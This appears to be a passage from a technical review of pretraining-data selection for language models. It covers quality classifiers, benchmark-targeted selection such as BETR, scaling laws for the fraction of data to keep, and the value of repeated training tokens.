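ARC-Easy accuracy rose under stricter cutoffs with four of the five classifiers, each of which used a different reference set. With the fifth, which used a collection of mathematical web pages called OpenWebMath, accuracy dipped at the smallest kept fractions. The paper's explanation is that this classifier selects documents that are too specialized. Accuracy was highest with ARC-Easy itself as the reference set, although it supplied only about 2,250 documents.

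ARC-Easy was also the only reference set on which the loss kept falling as k shrank, instead of following a U-shape. If a model perfectly reproduces the distribution of its training text, its loss on the reference set is

H(ref) + KL(ref ‖ kept).

H(ref) measures how unpredictable the reference text is and doesn't depend on k. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the kept text represents the reference set. In the three-way illustration, dropping "everything else" brings the kept text closer to most of the reference set, so the loss can fall. Also dropping the explanatory prose raises the loss sharply.

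To check whether the classifier was just matching the reference set, they compared it with CRISP, which is designed to do that. CRISP divides the crawl into clusters of similar documents and samples from each cluster in proportion to its share of the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference, CRISP gave a lower loss on OpenOrca, but the classifier gave higher accuracy on the benchmark. With ARC-Easy as the reference, CRISP's closer match also improved accuracy. Matching the reference set therefore works well when the set closely resembles the benchmark, but the classifier's tendency to select unusual documents can help when it doesn't.

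In a further experiment, the researchers used the top 20% of the crawl, as ranked by an OpenOrca classifier, as a new reference set. This set had more than enough tokens for training. They then trained a second classifier to recognize this text and kept the top 1% according to that classifier. A model trained on this 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, while one trained directly on the 20% set reached 50.1%.

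The result shows that having plenty of reference text is not a reason to train on all of it. It is weaker evidence for applying the classifier twice, because the cutoffs also differed (1% versus 20%), and stricter cutoffs had already improved accuracy in the simpler experiments. Training on the top 1% according to the first classifier would have separated the two effects. The large reference set was itself produced by filtering, so the experiment doesn't show that filtered web text beats a comparable amount of carefully written or edited text.

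Nait Saada and colleagues nevertheless conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text rather than by finding a small set of excellent documents. Their best evidence comes from another test of quality. They call text A better conditioned than text B if a model trained on A predicts unseen examples of B better than a model trained on B does. This could not happen with perfect training, so it shows that A is easier to learn from.

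They first tried this on documents whose tokens they had randomly shuffled. In most comparisons, models trained on a mixture with fewer shuffled documents also predicted the more heavily shuffled mixtures better. They then divided the crawl into separate bands by classifier score. Text from the average bands was better conditioned than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%, so a higher score did not always mean higher quality in this sense. The researchers suggest that the average bands may benefit from being more varied.

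This supports removing the bottom of the ranking, but it doesn't explain why accuracy on ARC-Easy kept rising at much stricter cutoffs. Both results could arise because a loose cutoff removes text that is hard to learn from, while a strict one also moves the training set towards the benchmark's style and subjects. Stricter cutoffs did bring the embeddings of the selected text closer to those of common benchmarks. The models were small and most of the evidence comes from one easy science test, so the experiments cannot show how much of the gain would carry over to other uses.

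### Selecting text that resembles benchmark questions

BETR, the method in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, makes this shift towards benchmarks deliberate. It embeds the benchmark examples and a sample of web documents, then ranks the documents by their similarity to each example. A document's score depends on its best rank across all the examples. BETR then trains a fastText classifier to distinguish the top 10% of the sample from the other 90%, and uses it to score the rest of the pool.

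Scoring each document by its best rank favors documents that are very relevant to one question, even if they are unrelated to the others. To reach the top 10% overall, a document had to rank in the top 0.002% for at least one of more than 14,000 examples. Using average relevance instead lowered the mean score on ten standard benchmarks from 62.2% to 58.2%. Even the top documents only moderately resembled the nearest question, so the method was mostly finding related text, not copies of the questions.

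BETR also did better than an ordinary quality classifier that used the benchmark questions as its reference set and scored 59.7%. That classifier distinguished benchmark questions from web pages with 99.5% accuracy, but this helped little, probably because it could rely on obvious differences in format without learning which web pages were relevant. Similarly, larger language models predicted which documents BETR would rank in the top 10% more accurately than fastText did, but they did not select better training data.

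BETR's compute multiplier over unfiltered text averages 4.7 but varies widely between benchmarks and between targets, as these figures for the Nemotron-CC pool show. Every method kept 10% of the tokens.

| Benchmark | DCLM classifier | BETR aimed at the ten benchmarks | BETR aimed at 39 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 3.2 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
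| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 3.3 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| WebQuestions (short factual questions) | 1.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 1.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Average accuracy on all ten | 1.9 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

The BETR paper suggests that selection helps most when particular documents hold most of the relevant information. A page about photosynthesis may help with many science questions, while almost any prose gives practice in resolving pronouns. This fits the low figures for WinoGrande, but it doesn't explain PIQA, where the multiplier depends almost entirely on whether the benchmark was a target.

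A multiplier below 1 means that selection did harm. When BETR targeted the 39 benchmarks other than PIQA, the model needed 2.5 times as much compute as one trained on unfiltered text to reach the same accuracy on PIQA, even though the average multiplier for the same selection was 3.0.

Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the results. BETR used the benchmarks' training questions, and using the test questions instead changed the average by only 0.1 points. Removing passages that overlapped with the tests from the DCLM pool lowered the average by 0.2 points. The researchers did not clean Nemotron-CC this way, because matching exact phrases cannot find questions that a language model has reworded.

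The table compares ways of choosing a tenth of the pool, so it cannot show whether a tenth is the right amount to keep. The best fraction to keep with BETR also rises with compute.

### Losses outside the target

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* also tests what happens to other abilities, using models of 6.7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The top 10% of the DCLM pool contains about 2.4 trillion tokens, so these runs did not have to repeat the selected text. The table gives the average scores:

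| Selection from the DCLM pool | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 44.2% |
| DCLM classifier | 64.8% | 46.3% |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0% | 46.4% |

Selecting data to target the ten standard benchmarks raised the average score on them by 3.2 points over unfiltered text but did not improve the average on the other 39. Among those 39, the score on symbolic problems, including arithmetic and logic, fell from 22.5% to 20.8%.

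Selecting text to suit the ten benchmarks raised scores on them without a matching improvement elsewhere, even though they cover factual knowledge, common sense and language understanding and so look like a reasonable test of general ability. BETR's developers describe this result as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

The losses were larger when the target was a single benchmark. In models trained on 140 billion tokens, selecting data only for LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, raised LAMBADA accuracy from 71.2% to 75.5% but lowered ARC-Easy accuracy from 72.3% to 63.7%. Selecting only for WebQuestions lowered the HellaSwag score by about 10 points.

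A broader set of targets reduces the problem. When the developers added the 39 benchmarks a few at a time, accuracy on the ten untargeted ones hardly changed from one target to five but improved steadily after that. This suggests that building a general-purpose model requires dozens of varied targets.

The DCLM classifier and the two versions of BETR had only 19% of their top documents in common. The DCLM classifier and the BETR version aimed at the 39 benchmarks shared 32%, yet the models trained on their selections performed almost equally well on both groups of tests. Very different tenths of a crawl can therefore be about equally useful, which is evidence against a single best subset.

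Marion and colleagues had seen a milder version of this dependence on the task in 2023. When they fine-tuned their models on six language-understanding tasks, no combination of score and kept fraction was best on all six. They note that this agrees with findings Leo Gao published in 2021.

### Comparisons with random text

Of the three scores Marion and colleagues tested, only perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, clearly beat random pruning. They found that keeping the middle of the perplexity range worked best, probably because very predictable text is repetitive and very unpredictable text is often garbled. Keeping the text with the lowest perplexity worked worst, though earlier pipelines had often done this on the assumption that predictable text was well written.

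Training on the middle 50% lowered perplexity on held-out web text by about 1% compared with training on the whole dataset, and the middle 30% did nearly as well. These gains are small, and every run on selected text repeated that text. The held-out text also came from the same crawl, so the test measured how well the models predicted web text, not how useful they were. In *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2026) also found random sampling to be a strong baseline, and they too repeated data.

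Shum and colleagues made the comparison without relying on repeats. Their method, PreSelect, selects documents on which better models have a lower loss. They measured the loss of six Llama models, whose ranking on a set of benchmarks they knew, on each of 900,000 web documents. A document's score is the share of the 15 pairs of models in which the model with better benchmark results also has the lower loss. They then trained a fastText classifier to tell high-scoring documents from low-scoring ones and applied it to the full pool.

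The idea behind PreSelect is that text which reveals a model's ability is also good for teaching it. This does not follow automatically, since an exam can measure knowledge well without being a good textbook. The evidence for it is that the selected text worked. The table gives average accuracy for models trained on 10% of a pool, with the same number of training tokens for every method:

| Model size | Training tokens | Random | DCLM classifier | PreSelect |
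|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 8 billion | 24.2% | 25.7% | 27.0% |
| 1 billion | 30 billion | 28.1% | 31.2% | 33.4% |
| 3 billion | 100 billion | 34.7% | 37.8% | 39.5% |

The advantage over random text was still 4.8 points for the largest model, but the advantage depended on the choice of tests. For the 1-billion-parameter model, it was 5.3 points on the tasks in the table and 3.1 points on a wider set of 15 tasks.

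Shum and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 300 billion random tokens. It averaged 31.3%, while a model of the same size trained on 30 billion selected tokens averaged 33.4%. They describe this as a tenfold reduction in compute. The model trained on random tokens still scored higher on LAMBADA, at 27.6% against 23.5%, and slightly higher on the harder ARC questions.

The tenfold figure holds for a fixed model size. At 300 tokens per parameter, the random run was far beyond the usual ratio of 20, and much of its compute therefore brought little benefit. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion random tokens used the same compute as that run and averaged 34.7%, more than the smaller model achieved with selected text. If the developer can choose the model size, the compute multiplier on these tests is therefore less than 10.

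The figure also excludes the compute used for scoring. If the 900,000 documents were of average length for the pool, running just the largest of the six Llama models over them took about 10²⁰ FLOPs, more than half the compute for training the 1-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens. A developer can reuse the finished classifier, so the scoring compute matters mainly for a single small run.

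Another experiment kept 30% of the pool instead of 10% and trained on 90 billion tokens instead of 30 billion. PreSelect's average rose only from 33.4% to 34.0%. This does not show which cutoff is better, because the kept fraction and the length of training changed together. The looser cutoff may have offset some of the benefit of longer training, or the small model may already have learned most of what it could.

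Selecting whole websites was much less effective than selecting documents. A method that kept the sites whose text best predicted benchmark results gained only 0.5 points over random selection. It filled the 30-billion-token budget with about 1,500 sites and discarded the rest, including Wikipedia. PreSelect raised Wikipedia's share of the text from 0.4% to 3.1%, but it also favoured fan fiction and erotica, so its score does not match what most people would call quality.

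*TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gains over random text. Its method groups similar documents into a tree of clusters and has a large language model rate a sample of up to 100 documents from a cluster. If the ratings are clearly good or clearly bad, the method applies that verdict to the whole cluster. If they are mixed, it examines the smaller clusters inside. The language model therefore had to rate less than 10% of the text.

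They prove that the average quality of the kept text is likely to be close to the chosen threshold, but the guarantee is loose. With K clusters in the final division, n ratings per cluster and a failure probability δ, the margin of error is

√(ln(1.3K/δ) / n).

With 1,000 clusters, 100 ratings per cluster and a 5% chance of failure, the margin of error is 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. One version of the method kept clusters with an average rating of just 0.2, and a margin that wide guarantees nothing about them. The experiments used a less cautious estimate of the error, so the evidence for the method is how well the trained models performed.

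They trained models of 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each, drawn either at random or from the top of the ranking. Selection improved the average result on eight benchmarks by 1% to 5%. These are relative gains, so a 5% improvement on an accuracy of 40% would be 2 percentage points.

The three pools they used differ greatly in size, and so in how much selection was possible:

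| Pool | Tokens in pool | Share needed for 172 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 4.13 trillion | 4% |
| The Pile | 334 billion | 51% |
| C4 | 173 billion | 99% |

For C4, the selected and random training sets should be almost identical. Any consistent gain there must come from chance or an undescribed difference in the set-up, and either could also explain small gains from the other two pools. Averaging each model's last ten checkpoints reduced some of the noise but could not remove variation between training runs with different starting parameters.

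The gains were again concentrated in particular tests. Averaged over all pools and model sizes, the two versions of the method improved results by 10% and 14% on the ARC science questions, but by only 3% and 1% on WinoGrande. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, which identifies educational pages, improved ARC results by 11% but barely changed scores on most other tests and slightly lowered some.

Gains are much larger between whole corpora from different years. OpenWebText, from 2019, consists of pages linked from well-rated Reddit posts. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, was selected from a far larger crawl using a classifier designed to find text that improves models. Training on UltraFineWeb takes only a twelfth as much compute to match the performance reached with 10¹⁹ FLOPs on OpenWebText, measured by average accuracy on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Improvements in model design and training methods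 over the same period reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

The twelvefold gain combines larger crawls, better text extraction and better selection, so it can't be credited to a smaller kept fraction. The gain also depends on which benchmarks are used. The Pile did much worse on these than the older OpenWebText, but they hardly test what a model might learn from the scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions in The Pile.

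At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOPs is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, so this training run would not have to repeat any of it. With a few times more compute, OpenWebText would run out, and the comparison would then reflect the size of each corpus as well as its quality.

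## Choosing the kept fraction for a compute budget

Most comparisons so far fixed the kept fraction, k, and varied the selection method. To choose k, a developer can rank the pool with one quality score, set cutoffs at several points in the ranking and train small models on the data above each cutoff. The best cutoff for a small model may be wrong for the planned run, so the developer also has to estimate how the best cutoff changes with compute.

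### From small runs to a winning cutoff

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* used BETR to rank the documents in Nemotron-CC by similarity to ten benchmarks, then made four datasets from the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%. It trained 53 models on each dataset, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and 1.1 to 152 billion training tokens.

They predicted accuracy in the same two stages as for the compute multipliers. For each dataset and benchmark, they first fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to the error on the correct answers, measured in bits per byte of answer text. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts bits per byte into accuracy. For any compute budget, they took the compute-optimal model size and training length and averaged each dataset's predicted accuracy over the ten benchmarks. The best cutoff for that budget is the one with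 the highest average.

Using bits per byte as an intermediate step helps with small models, whose accuracy is often near chance. On MMLU, where models normally choose between lettered options, bits per byte did not predict accuracy smoothly, so the researchers removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the answer texts.

The error bars come from a bootstrap. Each repetition resampled the original runs with replacement, refitted the curves and found the best cutoff again. After thousands of repetitions, the share in which a cutoff wins is an estimate of the probability that it is the best one.

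The bootstrap captures random variation between runs, but it can't reveal that the formula itself is wrong at larger scales. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that errors from the two stages compound. They fit accuracy directly to compute instead:

−log Q = A / C^α,

where Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. This version needs a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. In their tests it predicted the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger than any in the fit, with an average error of 2 percentage points. Neighbouring cutoffs may differ by less than that, although errors in two similar curves probably cancel in part. A developer can fit both versions to the same runs and distrust any winner on which they disagree.

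The learning rate is the training setting to tune separately for each cutoff, because Wang and colleagues found that dataset rankings depend more on it than on batch size, weight decay or the ratio of tokens to parameters. The BETR experiments used the same peak learning rate for every run.

Running this procedure for four cutoffs takes about 9 × 10²² FLOPs, nearly as much as a single training run of 10²³ FLOPs. This estimate adds up 6ND over all combinations of the eight model sizes and eight training lengths, which gives about 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs per cutoff. The experiment left out some combinations, but they were the smallest and add little to the total. Such a sweep makes sense before a run of 10²⁵ FLOPs, where it adds about 1% to the compute, or when many later runs will use the same ranking.

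### BETR's rule for the kept fraction

On Nemotron-CC, the best cutoff became looser as compute grew. The top 3% was the most likely winner below 10²¹ FLOPs, the top 10% around 10²² and the top 30% beyond 10²³. The researchers summarized this with a power law,

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25,

where F is the kept fraction in percent. By this rule, ten times more compute raises the best kept fraction by a factor of 1.8, and doubling the fraction takes sixteen times more compute. On the DCLM pool, the fit was F = 6 × 10⁻³ × C^0.14, which rises more slowly. The table gives the values from both formulas:

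| Compute (FLOPs) | F on Nemotron-CC | Nearest fraction tested on Nemotron-CC | F on the DCLM pool | Position relative to the small runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4% | 3% | 4% | Inside |
| 10²¹ | 7% | 10% | 5% | Inside |
| 10²² | 13% | 10% | 7% | Just outside |
| 10²³ | 22% | 30% | 10% | Far outside |
| 10²⁴ | 40% | 30% | 14% | Far outside |
| 4 × 10²⁵ | 100% | 100% | 23% | Far outside |

The paper's summary gives an optimal kept fraction of 3% at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 30% at 10²³, while the curve gives 4% and 22%. They differ because the experiment tested only four fractions, each about three times the one before. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 3% and 10% is 5.5%, and between 10% and 30% it is 17%, so a true optimum of 4% appears as 3%, and one of 22% as 30%. A developer who needs a more precise answer can test another fraction between the two best ones.

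The curves were fitted to runs of between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Over that range, the kept fraction given by the Nemotron-CC formula rises from 2% to 11%, so the experiment directly supports raising the fraction from about 3% to about 10%. The advantage of the top 30% is a prediction for budgets about 17 times larger than the largest of these runs. The team also trained models with 6 × 10²² FLOPs, but reported results only for the top 10%, which scored 67.5%, and the unfiltered pool, which scored 64.9%.

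The compute budget at which filtering should stop is even less certain. The Nemotron-CC formula reaches a kept fraction of 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, and the DCLM formula at about 10³⁰. Changing the Nemotron-CC exponent by 0.05, with the value at 10²¹ FLOPs held fixed, moves that point to 7 × 10²⁴ or 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, depending on the direction. The researchers chose a power law for its simplicity and note that another curve might fit better as F approaches 100%.

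Repetition did not cause the shift. The top 3% of Nemotron-CC holds about 190 billion tokens, and the longest run used 152 billion, so no run repeated any text. Earlier work on image-text models had found a similar shift, but its experiments repeated data. However, Nemotron-CC contains up to five rewrites of its best pages, so a strict cutoff may select several versions of the same content. This could make the top 3% less varied than its token count suggests.

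The BETR paper suggests that larger models can learn from noisier text and benefit more from its variety. This is plausible because a small model may lack the capacity to learn the subjects that a strict cutoff removes, while a large one soon learns most of what the remaining text offers. The experiment did not test this explanation separately.

The rule also leaves enough text for compute-optimal training up to a very large budget. The best ratio in these experiments was 10 to 12 tokens per parameter. At 11 tokens per parameter, a run following the Nemotron-CC rule could use about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, where F is about 74%, before it had to repeat its selected text.

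### Longer training of a model of fixed size

The rule assumes that the developer uses extra compute for both a larger model and more tokens. When BETR's developers fixed the model at 6.6 billion parameters and extended only the training, the best kept fraction followed

F = 0.26 × D^0.13.

Compute is proportional to D in this case, so the exponent on compute is 0.13 instead of 0.25. The top 10% still overtook the top 3% with longer training, but the top 30% did not overtake the top 10% at any budget below 10²⁴ FLOPs.

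Together, the two exponents suggest that the best kept fraction, F, depends more on model size, N, than on the number of training tokens, D. If F is a power law in both, and compute-optimal training increases both in proportion to the square root of compute, then F grows roughly as N^0.37 × D^0.13. Doubling the model size would raise F by about 29%, and doubling the training tokens would raise it by about 9%.

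The two rules give very different kept fractions for the small, overtrained models that many developers build. A model with 6.6 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens uses about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs. For this budget, the compute-optimal rule gives a kept fraction of 35%, while the fixed-size rule gives 13%. Neither figure is reliable for a run of that length, because both formulas come from runs without repetition, and this run would need about 7 passes over the selected part of Nemotron-CC under the compute-optimal rule and 18 under the fixed-size rule.

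### A second sweep with no clear trend

Nait Saada and colleagues, another team at Apple, ran a similar sweep and could not confirm the trend. They ranked RedPajama-V2 with ordinary quality classifiers, each with its own reference set, and varied the cutoff, model size and training length. After allowing for noise, they saw no clear relation between compute and the best k and called the results relatively inconclusive, although the appendix reporting them is titled "Optimal thresholds vary with compute".

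They suspect the disagreement comes from extrapolation, since BETR's conclusions extend beyond its measured runs. The objection is fair for the 30% result, but the change from 3% to 10% falls mostly within BETR's measured range.

The difference in scale is a better explanation. The largest training run that Nait Saada and colleagues list uses 1.3 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, or about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. On Nemotron-CC, the top 3% is still the best fraction at that budget in BETR's bootstrap, and the fitted curve passes the midpoint between 3% and 10% only at about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Even if BETR's rule is correct, only the largest runs in a sweep of this size would reach the budget where the best fraction first changes.

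Those runs were also far from compute-optimal. The listed set-ups have 23, 64 and 92 tokens per parameter, compared with the 10 to 12 that worked best in BETR's experiments. If much of the extra compute went into longer training, the best cutoff should have changed more slowly, as it did in BETR's fixed-size experiment.

Noise probably hid part of any remaining trend. The BETR paper trained ten models that differed only in their starting parameters and data order. The standard deviation was 0.24 points for the ten-benchmark average, but 0.49 for ARC-Easy, 0.85 for ARC-Challenge and 1.10 for MMLU. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is about 1.4 times as large. Nait Saada and colleagues judged cutoffs on individual benchmarks, including these three, so they could easily have missed a half-point difference that would be visible in the average.

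The selection methods and pools also differed. BETR selected text to match the benchmarks used to evaluate it, while most of the classifiers selected text resembling a general reference set. The exponent in BETR's rule fell from 0.25 to 0.14 when only the pool changed, so a third pool and another kind of score could well produce a weaker trend. Testing an ordinary classifier on Nemotron-CC with the full BETR grid would show how much the choice of score matters.

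Neither result therefore refutes the other. There is moderately good evidence for keeping a larger fraction of documents at larger scale when they are ranked by BETR's method, but weak evidence for doing so with quality classifiers in general.

### Filters with conflicting effects

*How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, gives another reason to doubt that one formula for k can cover every filter. The team built 23 datasets, together called QualityPajama, from about 3 trillion tokens of English web text. Fourteen came from filtering and removing duplicates, and nine contained text rewritten by a language model. The team trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, using each document only once, and fitted a separate scaling law to each dataset.

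In the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, larger exponents reduce the loss and larger coefficients raise it. Across the filtered datasets, the coefficients and exponents tended to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between A and α and 0.96 between B and β. An ideal filter would instead raise α and β while lowering A and B.

Successive filters didn't move the terms in a consistent direction either. Removing offensive pages raised α, but then removing pages with garbled text or computer code lowered it. Keeping only pages with a high PageRank, a score based on links from other pages, lowered it further, while removing duplicates raised it.

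A filter can also reduce the penalty for limited data while increasing the penalty for limited model size. In one set of fits, removing exact duplicates roughly halved the data penalty, B/D^β, for a model with 1 billion parameters and 40 billion training tokens, but roughly doubled the model-size penalty, A/N^α. The reduction was larger than the increase in this case, but the net effect depends on N and D. Ardalani and colleagues accordingly found that the best dataset for a fixed amount of compute was not always the best for a fixed model size or number of tokens.

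In other cases, the conflict between coefficient and exponent has little practical effect. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) fits the same formula to FineWeb and its more heavily filtered version, FineWeb-Edu. Filtering raised A from 217 to 601 and α from 0.30 to 0.36. The higher exponent outweighs the higher coefficient in models with more than about 13 million parameters. The same happens for the data term above about 57 million tokens, so both penalties are smaller for FineWeb-Edu at any realistic scale.

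The kept fraction does not fully describe a filter, because what a filter removes can matter more than how much. Removing exact duplicates kept 83% of the text, yet extrapolating from the fitted curves suggests that it reduced the compute needed for a given loss about a hundredfold. Keeping only pages with high PageRank discarded much more text and did not beat the dataset it started from.

QualityPajama compares different kinds of filter rather than different cutoffs on one ranking, and it measures loss on other text rather than benchmark accuracy, so it does not directly test BETR's rule. But its results show why the rule's coefficient and exponent may not transfer from one quality score to another. Moving the cutoff changes both the level and the slope of the loss curve, and the best k depends on where the curves for different cutoffs cross.

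Crossing points are hard to estimate when the curves are nearly parallel. Suppose two cutoffs have the same E, and at 10²¹ FLOPs the strict one has 1% less loss above E. If the loose cutoff's loss falls faster, with an exponent on compute that is 0.005 larger, the curves cross at

10²¹ × 1.01^(1/0.005) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

If the exponents differ by only 0.0025, the two curves cross at about 5 × 10²². An error too small to notice in the measured runs can therefore shift the compute budget at which the cutoff should change by a factor of seven.

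The fits in the study had larger errors than this. For 59% of the 299 combinations of training set and test set, the fitted E was close to zero, which would imply that text is almost perfectly predictable. The share was 82% among combinations with fewer than 30 runs and 26% among those with more than 45. Some of BETR's fits have the same problem, such as the one for the science benchmark SciQ on unfiltered text, where E is practically zero.

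Ardalani and colleagues corrected most of these cases by pulling E towards an estimate based on word statistics, with a stronger pull when the training and test texts were less alike. The share of near-zero values fell to 3.3%. The differences between filters remained, which suggests that bad fitting was not their only cause. But for about 16% of combinations, the uncertainty of the predicted loss was still at least as large as the prediction.

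Long extrapolations are especially doubtful under these conditions. At the compute used for Llama 3.1's largest model, the study's curves imply that the best ratio of tokens to parameters differs by a factor of up to 182 between filtered datasets. That budget is about 20,000 times that of the largest combination of model size and training length in the filtering experiments. In the BETR experiments, the best ratios were similar for all the selection methods tested, within the measured range.

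*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that the choice of training data generally affected small and large models in similar ways, even across a 175-fold difference in compute, although the effects could differ when the small model was much smaller. This supports using small models to reject clearly bad cutoffs, but they are less useful for choosing between neighbouring cutoffs, where a slight change in relative performance is enough to change which one is best.

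A developer should therefore measure k for the actual pool and quality score, and use BETR's rule only to decide which cutoffs to try. For a compute-optimal run of 10²³ FLOPs on Nemotron-CC, 10%, 20% and 40% would be sensible candidates. The largest trial runs should be as close to the planned budget as is practical and use the final run's ratio of tokens to parameters. If the difference between two cutoffs is within the error bars, the looser one is safer because it leaves more unseen text if the run turns out longer than planned.

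## What a repeated token is worth

In a run of fixed length, halving the kept fraction doubles the number of passes over the selected text. To judge whether better text justifies the extra passes, a developer needs to know how much training on a repeated token improves the model.

There are two baselines for measuring the value of repeated tokens. Comparing a run that repeats its data with a single pass over the same unique tokens shows how much the extra passes add, while comparing it with a run on fresh tokens at equal compute shows how much performance is lost by repeating data instead of using new text.

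Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, put both on one scale. Suppose a run processes D tokens, of which U are unique, and U_eq is the number of fresh tokens that would have given the same loss. The average value of a repeated token is then

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U),

which is 1 if repeats are as good as fresh text and 0 if they add nothing.

In one test, a model with 59 million parameters reached a loss of 1.0308 bits per byte when trained on 25 billion tokens for two epochs, and 1.0296 when trained on 50 billion fresh tokens. On a curve fitted to single-epoch runs, a loss of 1.0308 corresponds to 46.2 billion fresh tokens, so the second epoch added the equivalent of 21.2 billion and η was 0.85. The curve is so flat here that an error of 0.002 in the loss would put η anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12.

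### The effective-token formula

Later work on repetition mostly starts from a formula by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They assumed that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed share, 1 − δ, of the previous one. After R repeats, or R + 1 epochs, the number of effective tokens is

D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R U.

The terms after the first add up to U × R* × (1 − (1 − δ)^R), where R* stands for (1 − δ)/δ. If δ is small, (1 − δ)^R is close to e^(−R/R*), which gives

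D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

D′ then replaces D in the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. Fitting the formula to 182 training runs on C4, a cleaned web corpus, gave an R* of about 15.4. The corresponding δ is about 0.06, so each pass is worth roughly 6% less than the one before.

| Epochs | Effective tokens | Average value of a repeated token | Value of the next repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
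| 2 | 1.97 U | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 3.7 U | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 7.8 U | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 10.6 U | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 15.2 U | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 16.4 U | 0.16 | 0.002 |

As R grows, the exponential term approaches zero and D′ approaches U × (1 + 15.4), or 16.4 U. By this formula, a selected set of 100 billion tokens cannot be worth more than 1.64 trillion fresh ones, no matter how long training runs.

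That figure for the ceiling is quite uncertain. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted R* together with a similar discount for parameters, which applies when a model is larger than the compute-optimal size for U tokens. Without the parameter discount, the fit was only slightly worse, but R* fell to 2.9, which would put the ceiling at 3.9 U.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* traces part of the problem to the single-epoch baseline. Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted that baseline to published runs by Hoffmann and colleagues, and it explained only 71% of the variance in Muennighoff's own single-epoch runs. A baseline fitted to Muennighoff's runs explained 99%, and the discount for parameters then almost disappeared. When fitted to new models trained on FineWeb, the same effective-token formula gave an R* of 7.8, for a ceiling of 8.8 U. When fitted to Muennighoff's runs,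 with a corrected baseline and a looser rule for excluding outliers, it gave 23.8. R* therefore depends on the training set-up and the fitting method, and 15.4 is only one estimate.

### Where the four-epoch rule comes from

The advice that a developer can safely make up to four passes over the same data comes from direct comparisons in the same study. Muennighoff and colleagues trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model on 178 billion tokens, once with all the tokens unique and once with four passes over 44 billion. The run with repeated data ended with a validation loss only 0.5% higher.

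Benchmark scores followed a similar pattern. The team trained models of 2.8 billion parameters on 55 billion tokens each and averaged their scores over 19 tasks, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0. The average was 20.9% with fresh data, 20.6% with four epochs, 19.2% with 14 and 14.1% with 44. The standard errors were between 0.2 and 0.5 points, so the difference at four epochs could be due to chance.

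In these runs, repetition thus starts to do noticeable harm at roughly four epochs, though the team still found worthwhile gains up to about 16. Repeated tokens can be worth substantially less than fresh ones even when the difference in loss is small. By the team's single-epoch formula, training the 8.7-billion-parameter model on about 17% fewer fresh tokens would have raised its loss by the same 0.5%. Its four passes were therefore worth about 3.3 U, somewhat less than the 3.7 U in the table.

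### When another pass raises the loss

A more basic flaw in the effective-token formula is that it cannot predict overfitting, in which a model learns the details of the repeated text and gets worse at predicting new text. D′ never falls as R grows, so the predicted loss can level off but never rise.

Muennighoff and colleagues also saw the loss turn upward partway through training in some runs with 44 epochs, and the formula greatly underestimated the final loss. They left most such runs out of the fit, arguing that a developer can stop training earlier. That is reasonable advice, but the formula can't be used to work out when to stop.

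Chai and Xiong found the same flaw in a grid of smaller models. Of the 80 repeated runs they could compare with a single pass over the same tokens, 21 ended with a higher loss. No formula based on effective tokens can reproduce that, because it would have to assign the repeats a negative value.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* handles overfitting with a separate penalty. The simplest version is

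L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U.

Repeated tokens count fully in D, so they still reduce the third term. But each repeat also adds to the fourth term, a penalty that is larger for bigger models and smaller sets of unique text. The loss is lowest when another pass would raise the fourth term as much as it lowers the third.

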